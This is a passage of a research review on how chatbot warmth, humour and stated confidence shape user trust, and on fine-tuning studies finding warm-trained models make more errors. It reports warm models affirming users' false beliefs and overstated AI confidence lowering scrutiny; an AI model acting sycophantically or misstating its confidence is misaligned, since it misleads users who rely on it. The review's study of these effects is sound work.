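| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Share of initial approvers who switched to rejection |
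|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Without tailoring, warmth reduced the fall in confidence by 7.7 points after adjustment for participants' characteristics (p = .022). With tailoring, it increased the fall by a non-significant 4.0 points. Averaged over both, warmth reduced the fall by 1.9 points (95% confidence interval from a 6.5-point reduction to a 2.8-point increase). It would therefore be misleading to cite the experiment as showing that warmth makes an assistant less persuasive, because it did so in only one of two comparisons and nobody had a strong reason to expect the reversal in the other.

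Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and emojis made the untailored assistant look less competent, which would be a form of compensation, or made it look as though it was trying to sell something. The first idea draws on *The Dark Side of a Smiley* (Glikson, Cheshin and van Kleef, 2018), which found that smileys in formal settings make the writer seem less competent but no warmer. Participants did rate the plain assistant highest for honesty and lack of bias, at 5.1 out of 7 against 4.8 or 4.9 for the others, but a difference that small could be chance. The warm answers were also easier to read, and the effect of warmth alone was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for this.

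People's decisions differed little between the warm and neutral assistants. In the combined published counts, 57% of those who first approved the budget switched to rejecting it after talking to a neutral assistant, and the same share did after talking to a warm one. With about 150 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be as large as about 11 points in either direction.

The researchers suggest that warmth works mainly on people who are uncertain, and that participants had little reason to care about being wrong about a fictional city. The uncertainty explanation doesn't fit the design well, since people who had never heard of the flood barrier had little to be certain about. It may matter more that the quiz chatbot answered a question, while the Harborview assistant argued against named experts. People can become wary when someone who is trying to change their mind compliments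 them.

### What counts as warm

In both experiments, the warm version added praise and emojis to an assistant that people already found fairly warm. On a seven-point scale of perceived warmth, the neutral chatbots scored 4.8 in the quiz and 4.5 in the Harborview study. Other results suggest that people respond differently when a cold assistant is made kind than when a polite one is made exuberant.

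Kadambi and colleagues tested a wider range. In one half of their experiment, 58 people talked to a chatbot at minimal, medium and maximal levels of warmth and competence. Raising warmth from minimal to medium increased trust by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. Raising it from medium to maximal added only 0.06 points, which was not significant. A cold tone may therefore reduce trust, but these ratings don't show that warmth beyond the medium level increases it.

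In these conversations, competence affected trust nearly four times as much as warmth did, adding 2.31 points between its minimum and maximum. Much of this effect is appropriate, since the instructions could change the quality of the answers as well as how sure they sounded.

The ratings also showed a halo effect in both directions. Warmth raised perceived competence by about 0.4 points, and competence raised perceived warmth by about 0.9 to 1.1. No compensation effect appeared, even though each participant saw every combination and could compare them, which should favor such an effect. Kadambi and colleagues write that a friendly but incompetent chatbot was especially frustrating and seemed less human. However, they found no statistical interaction between warmth and competence on either measure, so there is little evidence that this combination carries an extra penalty.

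In the other half of the experiment, 57 people talked to a chatbot that varied in two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means understanding what another person thinks or wants, and affective empathy means sharing their feelings. Raising cognitive empathy from minimal to medium increased trust by about half a point. Raising affective empathy from minimal to maximal made the chatbot seem 1.3 points warmer, but affective empathy had no detectable effect on trust (p = .579).

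The benefit of cognitive empathy may have little to do with warmth. Instructing the chatbot to show more cognitive empathy raised participants' ratings of how well it understood them by only 0.3 points, but raised their ratings of its competence by 0.8. A chatbot that works out what a user wants can answer the question better, and participants may have trusted it more because its answers were better.

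### Kind, outgoing and joking chatbots

Warmth can also mean kindness or liveliness. In *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality on the Credibility*, Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026) tested the two separately. They started with chatbot answers about sights in Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of the film *Song of the Sea*. GPT-4 rewrote each answer to sound like a person high or low in one of five personality traits, while keeping the facts. Each of the 190 participants saw screenshots for a single trait and rated how credible the information was on a seven-point scale.

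| Trait of the chatbot | Credibility, low level | Credibility, high level |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.81 | 4.83 |
| Extraversion | 5.34 | 4.71 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.85 | 5.57 |
| Neuroticism | 5.20 | 4.58 |

The fifth trait, openness, made no significant difference. Agreeable answers, which were affirming and empathetic, scored a full point higher than disagreeable ones. Extraverted answers scored 0.6 points lower than introverted ones, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. "Amazing question!" sounds both agreeable and extraverted, so it could raise or lower credibility depending on which trait the reader responds to.

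The gain for agreeableness is partly a penalty for rudeness, because the published comparison is with a detached, sceptical chatbot rather than one that gave ordinary answers. The conscientious answers had the highest credibility, but they also averaged 208 words against 141 for the careless ones, and contained exact measurements and extra advice. People were therefore partly judging better information, despite the instruction to keep the facts. The neurotic chatbot worried about each step of the recipe and added "okay?" and "right?", so it is hard to tell whether its emotion or its doubt lowered its credibility.

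Humour looks like the riskiest kind of warmth, at least in Germany. In *Empathic, humorous, and…trustworthy?*, Jonas and Taddicken showed 36 people a scripted video of a voice assistant answering questions about nutritional supplements. Viewers rated its trustworthiness throughout on a slider from 0 to 100. The average rating was 66 overall, but it fell to between 33 and 39 after every joke, then quickly recovered. It fell to 51 after one of the four empathic remarks and didn't clearly change after the other three. Most of the high points came after the assistant cited a source, drew a distinction or explained a risk.

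All the viewers watched the same video, so there was no version in which the assistant made the same points without the jokes. Still, the drop occurred after each joke, which makes coincidence unlikely. In an online follow-up with 503 people, humour again led to short declines. The researchers sorted those viewers into four groups by the pattern of their ratings. Two groups were sceptical of the jokes and two were largely unaffected by jokes or empathy, so tone can have an average effect even when many people ignore it.

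A study of financial advice found the opposite effect of extraversion. According to Yazan and colleagues, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* that people trusted an extraverted AI adviser more, although its advice was objectively worse. People in that study judged an adviser, while Byeon and colleagues asked participants about the credibility of a text they saw only in a screenshot. An outgoing manner may help people like a source they are dealing with but make a paragraph of facts look less serious.

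### When ratings and choices disagree

Most of these experiments asked people how much they trusted a chatbot, and only a few recorded what people did next. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) did both and found that reported trust and behavior can move in opposite directions.

In one experiment, 360 people spent three minutes with a chatbot that asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, which made eight versions. Each person then decided how much of a notional €10 to give. Pessimism lowered trust by 0.22 points and perceived competence by 0.37, and left people in a worse mood. But people who talked to a pessimistic chatbot gave slightly more. The increase was small and borderline significant (p = .05), so the safer conclusion is that donations didn't fall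 when trust did.

Across participants, though, each additional point of trust went with €0.97 more in donations, and each additional point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. The more trusted tone still didn't raise more money, probably because these correlations partly reflect differences between people. Those inclined to trust a charity's chatbot may also be inclined to give.

Genç and colleagues suggest that gloomy conversations made people feel bad and that people donated to feel better, but the researchers didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the result is weaker evidence about warmth and belief, because people can donate to cheer themselves up without believing the chatbot any more than before. Optimism is also related to warmth but not the same thing. The contrast between emotional and rational appeals is arguably closer to a contrast in warmth. In that comparison, people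 rated the rational chatbot 0.36 points more competent, but trust and donations didn't differ significantly.

In the Harborview experiment, Yazan and colleagues similarly found that some versions of the assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts more than others did, but they detected no difference in decisions. They also asked about two kinds of trust: whether the assistant seemed honest and unbiased, and whether people felt secure and comfortable relying on it. Only belief in its honesty significantly predicted siding with the assistant in the final decision. People answered these questions after deciding, so some may have rated the assistant as honest to justify having followed it.

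A decision also measures trust more coarsely than a rating does. Someone whose confidence in the experts falls from 66 to 60 may still approve the budget. But a quiz answer can change even if the person would give the chatbot the same trust score, because a slight preference is enough to settle a close choice. This could explain how warmth affected agreement in the quiz while so few people mentioned it. Choices between right and wrong answers are the most direct evidence for judging leakage, and among these experiments only the quiz provides it.

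### How large an effect could escape notice

The quiz collected 1,194 answers, but each person saw only one tone, so the effect of warmth is estimated by comparing two groups of about 100 people. The 95% confidence interval around the increase of 0.72 runs from about 0.07 to 1.37. On the conversion used above, agreement with wrong answers would rise from 35% to between 37% and 68%, so the true effect could be trivial or alarming. When a study of this size finds a statistically significant result, the estimate is also more likely to be too high than too low, because a small measured effect would usually not have reached significance.

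The studies by Kadambi and colleagues and by Byeon and colleagues had even fewer people for each comparison (fewer than 60 for warmth, and about 38 for each personality trait). Both made up for this by showing every participant several versions and comparing each person's own ratings. This makes small differences in ratings easier to detect, but it also draws attention to tone. People will notice a chatbot's kindness if they have just talked to a curt one, but they may stop noticing it if they use the same chatbot every day.

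The results therefore conflict less than they seem to. People gave lower ratings to cold, rude or joking chatbots, and nobody found that adding cheer to an already polite one raised trust ratings. The quiz results suggest that added cheer can make people agree more often. The result for decisions about Harborview was null, but it is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect of that kind. An experiment that asked each person one question would need about 1,500 people for each tone to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement with wrong answers from 35% to 40%.

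## Experiments on how people read an AI's stated confidence

In most experiments, people respond to a model's stated confidence, often strongly, but they rarely notice when that confidence is misplaced. Keeping confidence separate from tone is worthwhile only if readers use the stated confidence, because even an accurate "I'm not sure" doesn't help someone who ignores or misunderstands it.

### What the model can tell and what the reader can tell

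Chatbots don't normally display their internal confidence, so readers have to guess from the text how reliable an answer is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared those guesses with the model's internal confidence. On multiple-choice questions, they measured this as the probability the model gave to its chosen option. On trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". People read the question and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

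The calibration gap is how much further people's estimates are from the model's actual accuracy than the model's own probabilities are. The discrimination gap is how much worse people are than the model at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The table shows how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one (guessing would score 50%).

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | People reading its explanations |
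|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

So the models had useful information about their own reliability, but very little of it reached readers. People were also worse calibrated than the models, mainly because they overestimated how often the answers were right. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so someone with reasonable expectations from everyday use would look overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap, which depends only on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

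A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (they scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest). Friendly remarks also add words, so some of the apparent effect of warmth could be due to length.

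### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The same experiment varied how sure the explanations sounded. For all three models, people were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure".

Steyvers and colleagues then used the ratings they already had to estimate what would happen if a model chose wording that fitted its internal confidence. Different people had seen the same question with different wordings, so the researchers could keep only the ratings where the wording fitted. For example, if the rule was to say "I am not sure" below 50%, a rating of an answer with 30% internal confidence would count only if that participant had read the "not sure" version. Both gaps were clearly smaller in these ratings than with ordinary explanations.

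But people's own answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Better wording helped them judge when to doubt the model, but not what to answer instead. It would be more useful to the quiz writer, who can look up when the Opera House opened.

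### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and were allowed to look things up. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four of the questions. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers chose those answers at random, so the doubt was unrelated to whether the AI was wrong.

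| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt on half | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt on half | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% | |

Kim and colleagues found that first-person doubt significantly lowered users' agreement with the system and raised their accuracy. Impersonal doubt also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. When they compared the two kinds of doubt directly, the only significant difference was in willingness to use the system, so these results don't establish that chatbots should say "I" when they are unsure.

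Comparisons within each group even point the other way. When an answer expressed impersonal doubt, agreement with it fell from 85% to 71%. With first-person doubt, agreement fell only from 80% to 73%, which was not significant. First-person doubt may instead have made people warier of the whole system. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, participants in the first-person group still answered correctly 44% of the time, against 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw any doubt. Participants' explanations fit this reading, with 21% of the first-person group blaming the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. General wariness is less useful than a confidence signal that shows readers which answers to check. But these are exploratory results from about 90 people per group, so they can't settle which wording is better.

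Random doubt helped here because the AI was wrong half the time. First-person doubt about a particular answer raised people's accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 when the AI was right. Impersonal doubt raised it by 15 points and lowered it by 12. If those figures held elsewhere, random first-person doubt would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time, and random impersonal doubt above about 57%. Many chatbots exceed both thresholds on everyday questions, so adding caveats to their answers at random could easily make people less accurate. Doubt that appeared mostly on wrong answers would keep most of the benefit and do much less harm.

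Few participants took the AI's doubt for politeness, the way patients may take a doctor's "possibly". Of the 186 people who saw the expression of doubt, 102 thought the AI had been unable to answer the question properly, and only a few suggested it was trying to look thoughtful or avoid blame. This AI was a search engine with a plain manner, though, so people might interpret a warm chatbot differently.

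### Confident wording and missed errors

Confident wording can also affect how carefully people read. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one AI explanation each. The explanation set out, step by step, why the AI had judged the behaviour in a picture and a short text to be morally acceptable or not. The researchers left some explanations intact and planted an error in the rest, by leaving out a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also randomly assigned hedged wording ("might", "perhaps"), neutral wording ("likely") or confident wording ("definitely", "without doubt").

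| Wording | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 41% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported fewer errors when the wording was confident, but their agreement and trust hardly changed. A questionnaire about trust would have missed this effect. Similarly, few people in the warm quiz experiment mentioned the chatbot's tone.

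Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording reduces scrutiny. Their percentages for the three wordings are hard to interpret because they seem to include the intact explanations, where reporting an error is a false alarm. Participants caught 39% of the missing steps, 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the inventions, an average of about 58%, which is higher than the figure for any of the three wordings. On intact explanations, 16% reported an error. Some of the drop with confident wording could therefore be a general reluctance to report errors, including ones that weren't there. But the drop was largest for missing steps, so confident wording probably did hide some real mistakes. Moral judgements also can't be checked against a known answer, and people might be quicker to challenge a confident claim about something that can, such as a date.

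### Numbers, labels and phrases

Readers can interpret a confidence score such as "70%" in different ways, even though it can't be mistaken for tact. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the reply that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One said that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between interpretations during the interview. Most still preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", because numbers seemed more exact.

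People disagree about where "high" confidence begins. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, note that earlier researchers found people treated 75% as high confidence in one study and as medium in another. Fregosi's team took this as a reason to use labels in their own experiment, since a label gives everyone the same category. But a label also leaves readers to guess how often "high" answers are right.

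Confidence phrases work well at the extremes but badly in the middle. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which shares some authors with the greetings experiment described below, reports that people in a trivia task relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's", though few writers would think of these two phrases as different. All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the difference between 52% and 68% may be mostly noise.

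How much people rely on a moderately confident phrase also depends on how the chatbot usually talks. In *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a trivia game with two agents. Both used phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", but one otherwise sounded certain and the other unsure. People relied on these phrases about 5 percentage points more when they came from the usually unsure agent. If training for warmth makes a model hedge more in general, readers may partly adjust, but those new to the model won't have had the chance.

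In the largest direct comparison of formats for expressing confidence, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw a percentage (85% or 30%), some a high or low label, some confident or doubtful language with sources, and some no indicator at all. Both confidence and sources had small effects on first impressions, which disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. This is a little discouraging, because a chatbot that gives a wrong answer with 30% confidence deserves more trust afterwards than one that gives it with 85%. People in the interviews said they would trust it more, but participants in the experiment seem to have given little credit for honest doubt, though each saw only one answer.

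In a survey of 1,000 users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways they checked an answer. They more often searched online or looked at the sources. An app that displays confidence by default may therefore reach more people than one that shows it only when users ask.

More detail about uncertainty does not always help either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at spotting its errors. A single uncertainty rating for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Readers may take detailed markings as a sign that the system is careful, and then trust the parts without a warning.

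### When the stated confidence is wrong

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice a ten-point shift in an AI's stated confidence, such as training for warmth might cause. They asked 126 people to work out which of three cities a photo showed, with advice from an AI whose average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group.

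| Average stated confidence | Participants who noticed it was too low or too high | How often people adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | (it was accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |

About a quarter of participants noticed that the AI's stated confidence was inaccurate, and most of the others thought it was appropriate. Because people relied on the stated confidence, moving it by ten points in either direction changed how often they followed the advice by 13 to 17 points and cut the benefit of the advice by roughly 40%.

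In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and showed them which of its practice answers were right. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration. They followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, so their results were not significantly better. A developer who found that a warm model overstated its confidence would do better to correct its stated confidence than to warn users about it.

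The benefit of accurate confidence can look very large in some experiments. Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence was calibrated, but by only 2 points when it was miscalibrated. The study used "calibrated" to mean high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, and "miscalibrated" to mean the reverse. But even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on about 10% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Because the experiment compared a signal that was never misleading with one that always was, the gain from fixing a typical model will be smaller.

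People can learn to distrust an AI's stated confidence if they find out which of its answers were wrong. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) had people judge 60 answers from a simulated AI that stated its confidence as a percentage. Participants bet up to 10 cents on each judgement, then learned whether the answer was correct. For one group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong but given with at least 70% confidence. That group bet about 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw only calibrated answers. Their bets stayed low through the 45 calibrated answers that followed.

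Five right answers with very low confidence did less harm. A single confident error had no clear effect on bets, but three did. The bets are a slightly odd measure of trust in the AI, because someone sure that the AI was wrong could also bet 10 cents. They more closely measure how much people trusted their own reading of its confidence. That makes the slow recovery more worrying for a developer, because people who stop believing the AI's stated confidence don't benefit from it even after it becomes accurate.

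Most chatbot users don't find out after every answer whether it was right. They are probably more like the participants who guessed cities without feedback, and will keep relying on the AI's stated confidence even when it is too high.

### Greetings and confidence together

Zhou and colleagues seem to have run the only experiment that varied both friendliness and stated confidence. In another round of their trivia game, 50 people played with two agents that used the same confidence phrases, from doubtful to certain. One agent also began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" or "Thank you for the question!". Participants saw only the opening of each reply, not the answer, and chose whether to rely on the agent's answer or look it up later. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer.

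This is close to a direct test of leakage, because the greeting varied while the stated confidence stayed the same. Greetings raised perceived warmth by 33% on average and perceived competence by 8%, which is a halo effect, but they raised reliance by only 1.7%. "I'm happy to help!" had the largest effect on reliance, at 2.9%, and "I'm here to help" had almost none.

The paper's claim that the average increase is statistically significant is doubtful. For the experiment with the certain and unsure agents, it reports a test with 1,998 degrees of freedom, which implies that the researchers treated 1,000 computer-generated resamples per agent as separate observations. Almost any difference would pass such a test. If they tested the greetings the same way, the result could easily be due to chance, because 50 people making 30 choices per agent is too little data to measure a difference of 1.7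 points precisely.

According to the abstract, people rely 30% more on models they see as more competent. This figure comes from comparing participants who thought the greeting made the agent more competent with those who didn't. The greeting may have increased both perceived competence and reliance, but people already inclined to rely on that agent may also have rated it as more competent.

Even taken at face value, the leakage from a greeting was tiny compared with the effect of the confidence phrases. In the game with the certain and unsure agents, reliance ranged from about 10% for doubtful phrases to 95% for certain ones. The design probably exaggerates this contrast, because people who can't see the answer have little to go on except the phrase. A short greeting is also a weaker form of warmth than the praise, emojis and offers of help in the quiz experiment.

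The published averages for greetings combine low-confidence and high-confidence replies, so they can't show whether warmth matters more when the AI expresses low confidence. Leakage would probably do the most harm in those replies, by persuading people not to check them. Testing this would require giving people full answers like the four Opera House replies, warm and neutral at both 60% and 95% confidence, and recording which ones they check.

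## Fine-tuning experiments on whether warmth makes models less accurate

The experiments on readers could keep an answer fixed and change only how friendly or confident it sounded. A developer who trains a chatbot to be friendlier can't keep its answers fixed, because the training may also change which questions it gets right. Two research groups have fine-tuned models on warmer versions of ordinary chatbot conversations, and in both studies the models then made more mistakes. The groups disagree about whether the warmth caused the additional mistakes or whether almost any further training on such conversations would have caused them.

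### Training five models to be warm

Ibrahim and colleagues started with ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT that users donated. They sorted the conversations by type of request and drew equally from each type, so that the models wouldn't learn to be warm only about poems or code. This gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies, and GPT-4o rewrote every reply in a warmer style.

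*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the preprint of the same study, includes GPT-4o's instructions for rewriting replies. GPT-4o had to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" while keeping every fact and adding little length. The researchers checked a random sample of 50 rewritten replies against the originals.

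They then fine-tuned five models on the new conversations: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. They measured warmth by using GPT-2, an older model, to calculate how much more likely a reply was after words like "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". This score rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested each model after its second pass. Human raters also found these versions warmer than the originals.

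The original and warm versions answered the same questions, with 500 each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if someone were asking about a relative), and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked each answer right or wrong. On a sample of 235 answers, it agreed with one human marker 90% of the time and with the other 86%.

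### How much accuracy the models lost

The warm models had higher error rates than the original models on all four question sets, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. Adjusted for model and question set, the average increase was 7.43 points. The original models were wrong on only 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the set, so the average relative increase was about 60%.

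The researchers also added remarks to the questions, such as the user saying they felt down or that their career depended on the answer. Sadness had the largest effect, widening the accuracy gap between warm and original models to 11.9 points. Admiration for the chatbot narrowed it to 5.2 points. Anger, happiness and closeness to the chatbot made no significant difference.

In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding "I think the answer is London". Warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. Most of that gap is the general loss of accuracy, because in the same analysis warm models made 7.6 points more errors when the user suggested nothing. The wrong suggestion added only about 3.4 points, though Ibrahim and colleagues present the 11-point gap as increased sycophancy. Their headline figure, that warm models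 are about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs, also seems to rest on total errors. In the preprint's results, the share of wrong answers to users with a false belief rises from roughly 24% to 35%.

### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

According to the paper's abstract, error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.43 points. Ibrahim and colleagues don't explain the range in the paper, but they list the results for each model in the preprint. This table shows how many points warm training added to the error rate in some conditions.

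| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Only about a third of the study's 90 combinations of model, remark and belief show a rise of 10 points or more, and nearly all of those come from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. So "10 to 30" appears to describe the worst-affected combinations, and the usual effect of warmth is smaller. The table also qualifies the finding about sadness, because sadness widened the gap for Qwen-32B and both Llama models but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

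Publicity for the study added to the confusion by reporting the increase in errors in two different ways. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) gives the range in percentage points, as the abstract does. In a press release with the same title, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write of "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a relative increase. If a model's error rate rises from 20% to 30%, it has risen by 10 percentage points, but the model makes 50 per cent more mistakes.

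### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the style of the training examples. To check for general damage, Ibrahim and colleagues gave the warm models two standard tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Most did about as well as the original models, and they refused harmful requests about as often. A broad loss of knowledge or safeguards is therefore unlikely for most models. The clear exception was Llama-8B, whose MMLU score fell by 8.6 points.

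Warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877. GPT-4o had instructions to accept an answer if any part of it was right, so a longer reply had more chances to pass. But adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

For the most important control, the researchers had the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional) and trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on them. The cold-trained models ranged from 3 points less accurate than the originals to 13 points more accurate. On plain questions, Qwen-32B lost about 1 point after cold training, compared with 10 after warm training. Llama-70B gained 7 points after cold training and lost 5 after warm training. Training on these conversations therefore doesn't always make a model less accurate, but these results don't show what would have happened if the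 tone had stayed the same.

The last control replaced training with a system prompt that asked the same three models for warmth, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the prompt and not from forgetting during training. Qwen-32B lost 4 points on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B gained 4 points on plain questions and hardly changed when the user stated a false belief. Asking for warmth can therefore make a model less accurate, but it doesn't always.

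### The same kind of conversations with the tone left alone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the ShareGPT data at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. The first kept ChatGPT's original replies. The second used warm replies throughout, following the earlier study's instructions. The third was adaptive, with a direct tone for facts and code, a firm one for correcting mistakes, a professional one for medicine, law and safety, and a warm one only for people seeking support.

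They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version. Each table cell lists the point changes in score after training on the original, warm and adaptive replies, in that order.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 / −7 | −5 / −9 / −5 | −14 / −5 / −12 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 / −6 | −9 / −6 / −7 | −3 / −2 / −2 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 / +2 | −3 / −4 / −5 | −10 / −9 / −10 |
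| GSM8K | −14 / +2 / −9 | +1 / −3 / +8 | −27 / −23 / −17 |
| Belief honesty | −16 / −8 / +20 | +32 / +34 / +37 | −26 / −11 / +4 |

The first three tests draw on question sets the earlier study also used. On these tests, the models lost an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies, 5.9 after training on warm ones and 5.8 after training on adaptive ones. Warm training lowered scores nearly as much as in the earlier study, but so did training on the original replies, whose tone had not been changed.

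Shi and colleagues conclude that "Warmth is not the root cause, the distribution shift is". They use "distribution shift" to mean the mismatch between the training data, which is long conversations, and the tests, which are mostly short factual and reasoning questions. A model that learns to imitate the conversations may get worse at the questions, whatever the tone of the conversations.

Some results differed from the averages. On TriviaQA, Llama and Qwen lost 4 points more accuracy after training on warm replies than after training on the original replies. This extra drop may not reflect lost knowledge, because the marking required an exact match with the expected answer and could count a chatty paraphrase as wrong. DeepSeek-R1 lost far more after training on the original replies than on the warm ones.

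### Why the two controls disagree

Suppose that training on these conversations changes a model's accuracy by *D* whatever the tone, and that warm and cold replies add further changes *W* and *C*. Then the total changes are:

- after warm training, *D* + *W*
- after cold training, *D* + *C*
- after training on the original replies, *D*

In the cold control, *D* + *C* was near zero or positive. That could mean that training did no damage and a cold style made no difference, or that training lowered accuracy by 6 points and a cold style raised it by 6. The second is possible because something about cold training made Llama-70B 7 points more accurate. Shorter replies may be the reason, since the test cut replies off at 300 tokens (a little over 200 words), which could end a long reply before it reached the answer.

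Shi and colleagues measured *D* directly for their own models. Subtracting *D* from the result of warm training gives a *W* of about +0.4 points on the three shared question sets, or about −1 without DeepSeek-R1. But *D* was probably smaller in the earlier study, because its models had less training.

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,617, used twice | 15,870, used once |
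| Learning rate (how far each step changes the model), open models | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| Models | Five, including Llama-70B and GPT-4o | Three, all about 8 billion parameters |
| Answers on the shared question sets | Free text, marked by GPT-4o | Multiple choice or exact match |
| Control | Cold replies | Original replies |

The original replies may also be poor examples to train on. They date from 2023 or earlier, while the cold replies were rewritten twice by GPT-4o, first to add warmth and then to remove it. If rewriting improved the replies in other ways, some of the difference between the two controls is not due to tone. A neutral rewrite by the same model would be a fairer control than either.

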